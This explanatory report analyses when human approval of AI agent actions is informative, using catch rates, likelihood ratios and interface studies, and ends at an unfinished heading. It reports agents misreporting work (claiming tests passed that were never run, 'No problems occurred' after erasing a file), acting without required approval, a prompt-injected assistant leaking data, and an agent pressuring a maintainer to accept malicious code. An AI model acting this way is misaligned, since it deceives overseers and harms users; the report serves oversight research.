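# When Human Approval of AI Actions Is Informative and When It Is Empty

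## What an approval step is and when it carries information

An approval step is a point at which an AI system waits for a person to accept or reject something before it continues. Approval steps matter most for AI agents. A chatbot's reader decides what to do with its text, but an agent can delete a file, pay an invoice or send a message under its user's name, and the user may only find out afterwards. Developers have therefore built many agents to stop and ask before certain actions. The person nearly always says yes. Whether that yes is evidence that the action was acceptable depends on how often the same person would have said yes to a bad one.

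### Agents, tool calls and prompts

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines such a model with ordinary software to call external tools. A tool is an operation that the software makes available, such as reading a file, searching an inbox or running a command. The model only writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the operation and supplies its arguments, such as the file to open or the recipient of a message. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls the surrounding software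 the "harness" and stresses that an agent's behaviour depends on the harness as well as the model.

An approval step is part of the harness. After the model writes a call, the harness can hold it and display an approval prompt before the software executes it. Of the safeguards that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) categorizes, only this one pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person.

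The plainest example is a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which works on a programmer's own machine. In Manual mode, it asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these questions as the default, but according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans has since become auto mode, in which an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Suppose Claude Code, in Manual mode, has changed some code and the next step is to run the project's tests. The prompt shown in Anthropic's documentation has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes; yes, with no further questions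 about commands that begin this way; yes, with a switch to auto mode; or no. The user can attach a comment to a no, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal. Commands that only read, such as listing the contents of a folder, normally run without a question.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an office assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Some steps later, the assistant asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the assistant is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. But the file contains raw invoice rows, which the assistant copied in because of instructions hidden in a vendor's note. A conventional approval prompt briefly describes the pending step but not where the file came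 from.

Commercial assistants ask similar questions, but not always when their settings require them to. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant, asked before deleting files in a folder. But the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that action to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Anyone judging an existing approval step would do well to check that the question appears at all.

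These are all examples of per-action approval, in which the person decides on each action separately before the agent takes it. Some systems instead ask the person to approve a batch of related actions or a whole plan.

### Three jobs for one button

People want different things from an approval step and seldom say which. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "human in the loop" to three older traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents unintended harm; in the debate about autonomous weapons, a person who authorizes a grave action; and in machine learning, a person whose responses become training data. In an agent's approval prompt, all three functions depend on the same click.

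To screen out bad actions, an approver has to reject them more often than good ones. An approver who can't tell them apart will stop some bad actions by luck, but will reject good ones at the same rate.

Approvals must also vary with the agent's behaviour to be useful for training. A developer can treat each approval as a sign of good conduct and train the model to earn more of them, but if approvers say yes about equally often whatever the agent does, the model learns nothing about harm. Mitchell and colleagues think the result could be worse than uninformative. A tired approver accepts whatever reads fluently, so training on those approvals would favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next approver's job harder. Each step of this argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements of the feedback loop in a working product.

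A signature can settle who is responsible for an action even if the signer never read what they approved, though that doesn't make the result fair. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a human in an automated process may fill, including correcting errors, carrying liability, slowing the process down, preserving a job, and serving as proof that somebody did something about the risk. Crootof and her coauthors suspect that many humans in the loop now play this last role, whether or not they also do useful work in another. They use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without any real power over the outcome. In their view, a person may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

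Almost any approval prompt is enough for an organisation that only wants a name on the record. If the organisation wants approvals to stop harmful actions or teach the system, they have to be informative, and there are ways to measure whether they are.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Approval is informative when the approver is more likely to approve acceptable actions than harmful ones, because the approval is then evidence that the action is acceptable. It is empty when the approver is about equally likely to approve any action, which is commonly called rubber-stamping. Most approvers fall between these extremes, and three numbers are enough to describe where.

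- The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the approver rejects.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the approver rejects.
- The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful.

Catch rate and false-alarm rate depend on the approver and the particular prompt they see. The approver has no control over the base rate, which depends on the agent and the setting it works in.

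A catch rate by itself is easy to misread. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answering permission prompts approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, a catch rate of about 60%. That figure doesn't show whether the participants did well, because someone who rejected six in ten actions at random would match it, and someone who rejected everything would beat it.

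Hossain and colleagues measured both rates. Twenty of their volunteers saw only conventional prompts, and each judged six harmful and six harmless requests. They approved 66 of the 120 harmful requests and 110 of the 120 harmless ones, taking a median of 16.3 seconds. The catch rate was 45% and the false-alarm rate was about 8%. These approvals were informative, but not very, because the volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests.

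Psychologists have long studied decisions of this form using signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to the oversight of AI. The theory is useful here mainly because it separates two meanings of "careful", sensitivity and criterion, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes for an overseer who accepts or rejects a model's recommendations. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting. A manager who tells approvers to be stricter may change only the criterion. The approvers will then reject more of everything, which raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, but they will be no better at telling flawed work from sound work.

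### What a yes is worth

Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The share of approved actions that are harmful is then

harmful share of approved actions = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

The top line counts the harmful actions that slip through. The bottom line counts everything that passes, harmful and acceptable together.

The part of this that belongs to the approver is the likelihood ratio of a yes,

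likelihood ratio of a yes = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)

which compares how probable a yes is for a harmful action with how probable it is for an acceptable one. To use it, take the odds that an action is harmful before anyone looks at it and multiply. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which is the exact meaning of empty approval. The further below 1 it falls, the more a yes reassures. For the conventional prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, the ratio is 0.55 / 0.917, or 0.60, so a yes cut the odds of harm by 40%.

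The share of approved requests that are harmful depends heavily on the base rate. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, and 37.5% of the approved ones were. If 2% of requests were harmful and the approvers performed as well, 1.2% of the approved ones would be harmful. But they might perform worse, because someone who sees one harmful request a month has less reason to stay suspicious than someone who sees six in a sitting of twelve.

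At the other extreme, Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, and that 44% were wrong even when a human reviewer had taken part. If the two sets of cases were otherwise alike, which is a large assumption, the likelihood ratio was about 0.06, far better than the volunteers'. Still, nearly half of the accusations the reviewers approved were wrong, because so many of those they received were.

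### Two approvers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Approver A rejects 70% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest. Approver B rejects 6.3% of all actions at random, without reading the prompts. B's counts in the table are long-run averages.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected, of 20 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Acceptable actions rejected, of 980 | 49 | 61.7 |
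| Approval rate | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Harmful actions approved | 6 | 18.7 |
| Harmful share of approved actions | 0.64% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 0.32 | 1 |

When A approves an action, the risk that it is harmful falls to about a third of what it was. B's approval carries no information, because 2% of the actions B approves are harmful, the same rate as before B's review.

Mutual information expresses the difference as a single number. It measures how much a decision reduces uncertainty about whether the action is harmful, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before any decision, the uncertainty is −*b* log₂ *b* − (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *b*), which is about 0.14 bits for a base rate of 2%. It is small because "acceptable" is nearly always the right guess. After A's decisions, the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.10 bits, so those decisions carry about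 0.04 bits of information. B's decisions carry none because they leave the uncertainty unchanged. An approver who passed the harmful actions and blocked the good ones would also get a high score, so mutual information should be read alongside the likelihood ratio.

Influence over the outcome is a separate quantity. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses the same mathematics to measure a human's causal responsibility, meaning the person's actual contribution to what a system does. The score is the share of uncertainty about the system's output that remains once you know everything the automation did. If the agent presents all 1,000 actions in the same way, only the human's answer determines which ones go ahead, so A and B both score the maximum of 1, even though B's answers provide no information about harm.

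An approval rate alone doesn't show whether approval is informative. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. That rate is consistent with users who have stopped reading the requests, but also with excellent approvers working with a well-behaved agent. If 2% of actions were harmful, an approver who never made a mistake would approve 98%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which actions were harmful.

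Only 14 of A's 63 rejections (22%) were of harmful actions. A wrongly rejects only one acceptable action in twenty, but acceptable actions are so much more common than harmful ones that they account for the other 49 rejections. This may be tolerable when the aim is to stop harm, but it is more of a problem for training. A developer who treated every rejection from A as an example of bad conduct would mislabel more than three quarters of them.

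### When asking is worth the trouble

A question costs something even when the answer is good. Asking beats letting every action through only if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of wrong rejections plus the approver's time. Per action, with *H* for the cost of a harmful action, *W* for the cost of wrongly rejecting an acceptable one and *T* for the cost of the time one answer takes, the condition is

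*b* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *W* + *T*

Suppose a wrong rejection costs $20 in delay and rework, and each answer costs 30 cents, or roughly sixteen seconds of time for someone who earns $65 an hour. Over the 1,000 actions, A's wrong rejections cost $980 and A's time costs $300. A prevents 14 harmful actions, so the approval step pays for itself once a harmful action costs more than about $91.

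There is also an upper limit. Six harmful actions still get past A, and if each did enough damage, it would be cheaper to forbid this kind of action outright and lose the 980 good ones. At these prices, that happens when each harmful action does more than about $3,050 of damage, so asking A makes sense for harms between $91 and $3,050.

For B there is no such range. B's random rejections would beat allowing everything only if a harmful action cost more than about $1,220, but above about $960 forbidding everything is already cheaper than asking B. This holds at any prices, because an empty approver is in effect a random mixture of allowing and forbidding, and always following the better of those two rules does at least as well as mixing them, even before paying for the approver's time.

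The same quantities determine how suspicious the approver should be. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies signal detection theory's formula for the best threshold to people who classify events with and without an automated aid. In the notation used here, the approver should reject an action when the evidence is more than (1 − *b*)*W* / (*b* × *H*) times as likely to come from a harmful action as from an acceptable one. If a harmful action costs $500, the threshold is 1.96. The approver should then reject an action when the evidence is twice as likely to come from a harmful action, even though the action is still probably acceptable.

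### Four features of the task

These numbers can all vary for the same approver, who may catch most bad actions of one kind and almost none of another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats accessible, observable and timely cues as a precondition of successful monitoring, and all three properties depend on the task and the interface. Four features of the task strongly affect whether an approval can be informative and how much harm a mistake does.

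*Observability* is how much of the relevant information (the action, its effects and the steps before it) the approver can see when deciding. Approving the command `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorizes whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, so a prompt that shows only the command offers little observability.

*Verification asymmetry* is the difference between the effort of doing a task and the effort of checking the result. For example, finding an hour when eight colleagues are all free can take a long time, but checking a proposed hour takes one look at each calendar.

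*Feedback delay* is the time between an action and when its real effect becomes known. An email to the wrong person may bring a puzzled reply within minutes, but a mistake in a backup schedule can stay hidden until a disk fails the following year.

*Reversibility* is how easily someone can undo an action, if at all. Someone can easily restore a document from the trash but can't easily take it back after emailing it to a customer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore classifies actions by reversibility as well as by the damage they could do.

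## What the approver can see

An approver judges an action from the prompt and from whatever they already know. If a harmful action and an acceptable one produce the same prompt, even a careful approver will reject both equally often, and the approval is empty. More generally, the data processing inequality from information theory implies that an approver's answers can't carry more information about harm than the display and the approver's own knowledge contain together. Telling people to concentrate may bring them closer to that limit, but raising it takes a better display or an approver who looks things up elsewhere.

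An approval prompt can leave out the exact arguments of the action, its effects, the earlier steps needed to understand it, or work the agent failed to do.

### Arguments

Suppose an assistant asks, "Send the signed contract to Dana?" The user knows one Dana, a colleague, and says yes. But the tool call contains an email address that the question didn't show, and that address may belong to another Dana at another firm. The user would need to see the address to catch the mistake.

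This gap is the easiest to close, because the harness must have the arguments to carry out the call. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends but doesn't require that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, so that data doesn't leak by accident or through an attack. The standard doesn't prescribe any particular interface. The software can also execute something different from what the person approved, so Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the arguments change after the review.

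An approver may also interpret a command differently from the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a case in which an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. A tilde without quotation marks or an escape character means the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. Anyone reviewing the command would have seen the file name they expected.

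### Effects

The prompt for the earlier example, `python3 setup.py`, shows the full command, but it looks the same whether the script installs a library or uploads the user's passwords. The approver could open `setup.py`, but the script can load other files, download packages and start other programs, so reading it may not reveal everything the command will do. Reviewing code is also much more work than answering a prompt.

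Sometimes the agent has no better information than the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `cargo build`, a command that compiles a Rust program. The approval prompt shows only a routine build, but if the project relies on a malicious outside package, that package's build script can read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and change the user's command-line settings.

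Long commands have the opposite problem from a sixteen-character command that could do anything. An approver might have to decipher a dense line of code to find a trivial edit. For example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a small shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. One of the answers the user could choose would also have stopped Codex from asking about later uses of `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place.

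The same study analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without demonstrated harm. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, users had auto-approved actions, for instance by turning on a mode that turns off all approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. At least six reports involved both problems, since the two counts add up to 111.

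The counts can't show how often prompts catch mistakes, because people post about the files they lost and rarely about a prompt that made them stop in time. The counts do separate two problems that need different remedies. A clearer prompt might have helped in the 31 cases, but it wouldn't help a user who has turned prompts off.

The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that lets a command run but keeps its changes apart from the real files until the user has reviewed and accepted them. In one example, the review screen lists a change to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, the file that determines who may log in to the machine, and shows the attacker's key that the command added. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses the command before a sensitive read and asks the user, "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" In the `cargo build` example, this question would appear when the malicious script tried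 to open the key. A person can answer it without understanding anything about the build.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, and YoloFS held them for the user to judge. However, YoloFS covers only files, and emails and payments have no such holding area unless somebody builds one.

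### Earlier steps

In the earlier invoice example, the request to send `report.csv` to the auditor looked fine because the prompt didn't show that the assistant had filled the file with raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a permitted action completes a workflow that the user has forbidden.

An approver can recognize a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from the proposed call and its arguments. Recognizing a cumulative violation requires connecting the call to earlier events. Highlighting the recipient would expose the prohibited transfer but not the invoice problem. An approver could open `report.csv` and see the raw rows. But if the user had forbidden any use of salary data and the file contained averages calculated from it, even opening the file might not help.

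Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval interface for such cases. A recorder behind the interface logs every tool call with its real arguments and effects. A tracker gives each new file the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it. The tracking is deliberately cautious, because the agent may not have copied anything sensitive from a given input. Before a consequential action, a monitor computes the combined effect, compares it with the user's restrictions, and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

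The screen shows the approver the user's original instruction word for word, the file's history, and the exact transfer awaiting approval, but not the verdict. It also shows, directly above the buttons, a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. The approver can open the events behind this statement, and decides whether the statement conflicts with the instruction.

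To test the design, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 participants equally among four interfaces. The 20 volunteers described earlier were the group with the conventional prompt. The other three groups judged the same mix of harmful and acceptable requests, which made 960 decisions in all. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. The interfaces were:

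- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action;
- a prompt that added the exact arguments;
- a chronological log that also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier event;
- the Ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the consequence.

The table gives their results for each interface and three measures calculated from them. The likelihood ratio of a yes is defined as before, and lower is better. Its inverse is how many times as likely approvers were to say yes to an acceptable request as to a harmful one.

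| Interface | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Acceptable requests approved, of 120 | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Inverse | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 0.48 | 2.08 | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 0.37 | 2.69 | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
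| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 0.28 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

Approvers were about 1.7 times as likely to approve an acceptable request as a harmful one with the conventional prompt, and about 3.5 times as likely with the Ledger.

Participants who saw more also rejected more acceptable requests, so they may simply have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory can separate this from a real improvement. Its standard measure of sensitivity is

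*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

where *c* and *f* are the catch rate and false-alarm rate, as before, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If people only became stricter, *d′* would stay the same. Here it rose from 1.26 to 1.77. Participants did become readier to reject, but they also got better at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones. (These are rough values, since they pool the answers of people who may differ a good deal.)

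Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the Ledger. The evidence for the second fall is weak. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimate was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval running from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so reorganizing the same facts may have made no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, participants did equally badly with both interfaces, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

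There are other reasons for caution. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the analysis was exploratory, with no plan registered in advance. Half of the requests were harmful, which is far from normal working conditions.

The base rate also affects whether the better display is worth its cost. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and people perform as they did in the study. Compared with the conventional prompt, the Ledger would stop about six more harmful actions, but people would also reject about 57 more acceptable ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. At the prices used earlier, $20 for a wrong rejection and $65 for an hour of the approver's time, the Ledger would be worth using if a harmful action cost more than about $235, which is likely for a leak of customer data but not for a badly named file.

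The participants also saw only correct statements about consequences. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The full monitor caught 86.2% of cumulative violations, but only 60% without the links between files and their sources, and 20% without any record of earlier steps. It caught 63.8% when some of the tools' activity was missing from that record. An organization that wants to show approvers the history of an action therefore has to log the tools' activity thoroughly first.

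### What the agent left undone

Suppose a coding agent asks, "All tests pass. Merge this change into the main branch?" *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports a real session in which an agent wrote "All tests pass" without having run any tests. It had only read files and searched the text of the tests.

Omissions are hard to display because even a complete log of the agent's actions has no entry for a test it didn't run. The approver has to know what should have happened and notice that it is missing. An interface could help by marking any claimed outcome, such as passing tests, for which the log contains no action that checked it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest.

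Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for real developers and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of them. The paper separately classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. Because users had noticed these errors, the collection probably underrepresents the kinds that users tend to miss.

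The false claims often accompany real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded it to the wrong place, so the proposed change the user was waiting for hadn't been updated. An approver who asked for evidence would have seen 225 tests that really had passed but didn't show whether the upload had gone to the right place.

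### Who wrote the display

Many of these problems get worse when the agent supplies the description that the approver relies on, because the same process then chooses the action and produces the evidence for judging it. Instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads may distort both the action and the description.

An agent's summary is also very selective. Across 5,115 coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent's final report referred to 9.4% of its actions on average. Some omission is reasonable, since the median session had 59 actions, too many to list in a useful report. In sessions where the agent had stated a plan, the report tended to match its actions when it followed the plan. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead (the rank correlation was about 0.55). This is more worrying for an approver, because departures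 from the plan most need attention. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't establish that individual claims in the reports were false.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models could learn about coding agents' work from different sources. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, covering what had failed, what the agent had decided and what risks remained. Models that saw only the agents' reports scored 52.0%. Those that saw everything displayed in the terminal, the window where the agent works, scored 73.6%, and those that saw the full record scored 92.7%. The terminal text was about four times as long as the reports, so a busy person might get less out of it than the models did.

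In one task, an agent discovered that its change could cause a server error for some users. If they changed their password on one device, the site could fail on another instead of logging them out. The agent's progress reports didn't convey this. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents their questions directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly, so much of the missing information was available on request, but an approver who has never heard of the password problem has no reason to ask about it.

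Briefly mentioning a problem may not be enough either. Most of what readers failed to recover from the reports was mentioned in them, but in too little detail (55% according to one human annotator and 59% according to another).

An independent record avoids some of this because software writes it as the calls happen. Michael and Roesner had such a record when the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the call was tagged as needing no approval. When asked for a reason, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the user's request. The log is better evidence of what happened than this explanation, which is just more text from the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report with an even clearer example, in which an agent wrote "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

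A supplier's description of what a tool does, such as a label saying it only reads data, is only as reliable as the supplier, so it needs similar caution. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

An independent record still has to reach the approver in a usable form, and any summary of it is one more thing the approver has to trust. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement in the Ledger could mislead people, and they propose testing whether approvers notice deliberate errors. Until someone runs that test, the links from each statement to the underlying events are an important safeguard, though they work only if people follow them.

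### Goal, plan and execution

An agent can do a task the wrong way and still produce a correct result and a complete record. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. They studied it for Data & Society, a research institute, in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

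In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. If the agent had shown the numbers on screen and asked, "Save these results?", an approver would have had no reason to refuse.

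Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame of its walk. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

The lead researcher had a quick way to check such work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their traces on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong early in the analysis. This check takes seconds and doesn't require reading logs, but it works only for someone who knows how flies walk. It can also miss labels that are one frame off, because the traces can still alternate perfectly.

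Passi and Singh conclude that builders should choose a few cues that expose consequential failures instead of displaying everything. They have a point about volume, since in one study they cite, five cooperating agents produced a 7,230-word log while answering a single geography question. But choosing those cues requires knowing in advance which failures matter, and the shortcut with the single fly surprised people who knew the task well. Their fieldwork shows how such errors escape notice but doesn't measure how often they do. The scientists were also reviewing finished work and had more time than someone facing an approval prompt usually has.

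### A review that worked

People can stop a seriously harmful action when they have enough to look at. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent submitted a malicious code change to a public open-source project. The project's human maintainer refused the change, even though the agent had tried to pressure them to accept it.

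The maintainer had advantages that many approvers lack. The maintainer could inspect the proposed code instead of relying on the agent's description of it, and the change would not become part of the project until the maintainer accepted it. Other people could inspect it too. A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a university student warned the maintainer that it was malicious. An approver responding alone to a prompt on a laptop gets no such warning. AISI still judged that in several of the cases it investigated, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

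## Whether checking is easier than doing

The maintainer who refused the malicious code change could open every line of it, but somebody still had to work out what the lines would do. The amount of work this takes varies enormously between tasks. Some results take a few seconds to check however long the agent spent on them, and others take longer to check than to produce. If checking a result takes as much work as producing it, an approver with half a minute can only guess.

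### From a sudoku to a strategy memo

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how tasks vary in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Sudokus are at the easy end. Solving one can mean trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid only requires inspecting its 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged. The checker doesn't need to know how to solve sudokus. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that people can safely use a mathematical proof found by an AI system without understanding how the system found it, because they can check the proof itself.

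Code is harder to check, since following someone else's program can take as long as writing one. Tests help by running the program on inputs whose correct outputs have already been worked out. An approver with a good set of tests only has to see whether the program passed, though the approval is then only as reliable as the tests. Wei argues more generally that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition.

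Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as much work as calculating it. The checker has to add the numbers again, so an approver who does this properly gains nothing from the agent's help.

An essay full of factual claims takes longer to check than to write. Some of the checking is quick. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) suggests clicking a link to find out whether an AI system invented it. But a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim, or that later research hasn't overturned the claim.

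*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists do this slower kind of checking. Researchers with PhD-level expertise judged claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. 143 claims whose correct answers the study team already knew were mixed in. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly, even though they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, since 120 of the 143 were false. The finished collection of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim.

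A memo recommending that a company open an office in Canada is among the hardest kinds of work to check. An approver can check the memo's figures but can't tell by inspecting it whether the recommendation is right, because the directors may disagree about what the office is for and its success depends on future events.

### Verifier's law

Wei's main interest is in training. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts and a score for each attempt determines what it learns. That requires some way of scoring attempts. Wei's "verifier's law" therefore holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions:

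- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Speed*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalability*: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank solutions by quality, as well as to separate right from wrong.

A sudoku meets the first four, and the Canada memo meets none. An approver mostly needs agreement, speed and low noise. Without an agreed standard, two careful approvers can give opposite answers and both be right. If the check is slow, people skip it. If it is noisy, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate move closer together, which makes the approval less informative. Ranking matters less because the approver only has to say yes or no.

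Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark that doesn't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the evidence comes from a sample selected for being easy to check.

If the law is even roughly right, agents will become most reliable at tasks that are easy to check, and software can often do those checks without a person. A growing share of the proposals that still need human approval will then be ones that people are bad at judging.

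### Looking in one place and looking everywhere

Much of the difference between these tasks comes from the form of the claim the approver has to judge. "All eight of you are free on Tuesday at three" is a claim that a suitable time exists, and it names the time, so the approver can check it quickly. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that for most hard web searches with a definite answer, confirming a candidate also takes less work than finding one, and that the gap widens as the search gets harder.

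"Nobody else needs to be at this meeting", "these are all the invoices" and "this script will do no damage" are all claims that something doesn't exist. An approver can justify rejecting such a claim by finding one counterexample, but to justify approving it, they have to look everywhere a counterexample might be.

Spot checks help only with common faults. Suppose an agent has drafted 400 emails to customers and the approver reads 20 of them, picked at random. If 40 of the emails quote the wrong price, the approver has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If a single email contains another customer's bank details, the approver has a 5% chance of finding it.

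Completeness is especially easy to misjudge because every item on an incomplete list can be correct. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent that searched an archive through a tool that returned at most 20 documents. For one search, 4,772 documents matched, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". A checker who compared the agent's answer with that output would have found no discrepancy. The researchers then rewrote misleading messages of this kind to disclose what was missing. Over 1,200 runs, the new wording reduced agents' unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values by 62 to 92 percentage points. The new wording also included instructions on how to behave, so disclosure may not account for the whole reduction. A message reading "20 of 4,772 documents" would also show a human approver, in one line, that the list was incomplete.

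But people don't always find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published results on how people review medical documents. In one study, physicians caught planted omissions and planted factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. They may have caught too few of either for any extra difficulty with omissions to show clearly. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions.

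### Wentworth's argument

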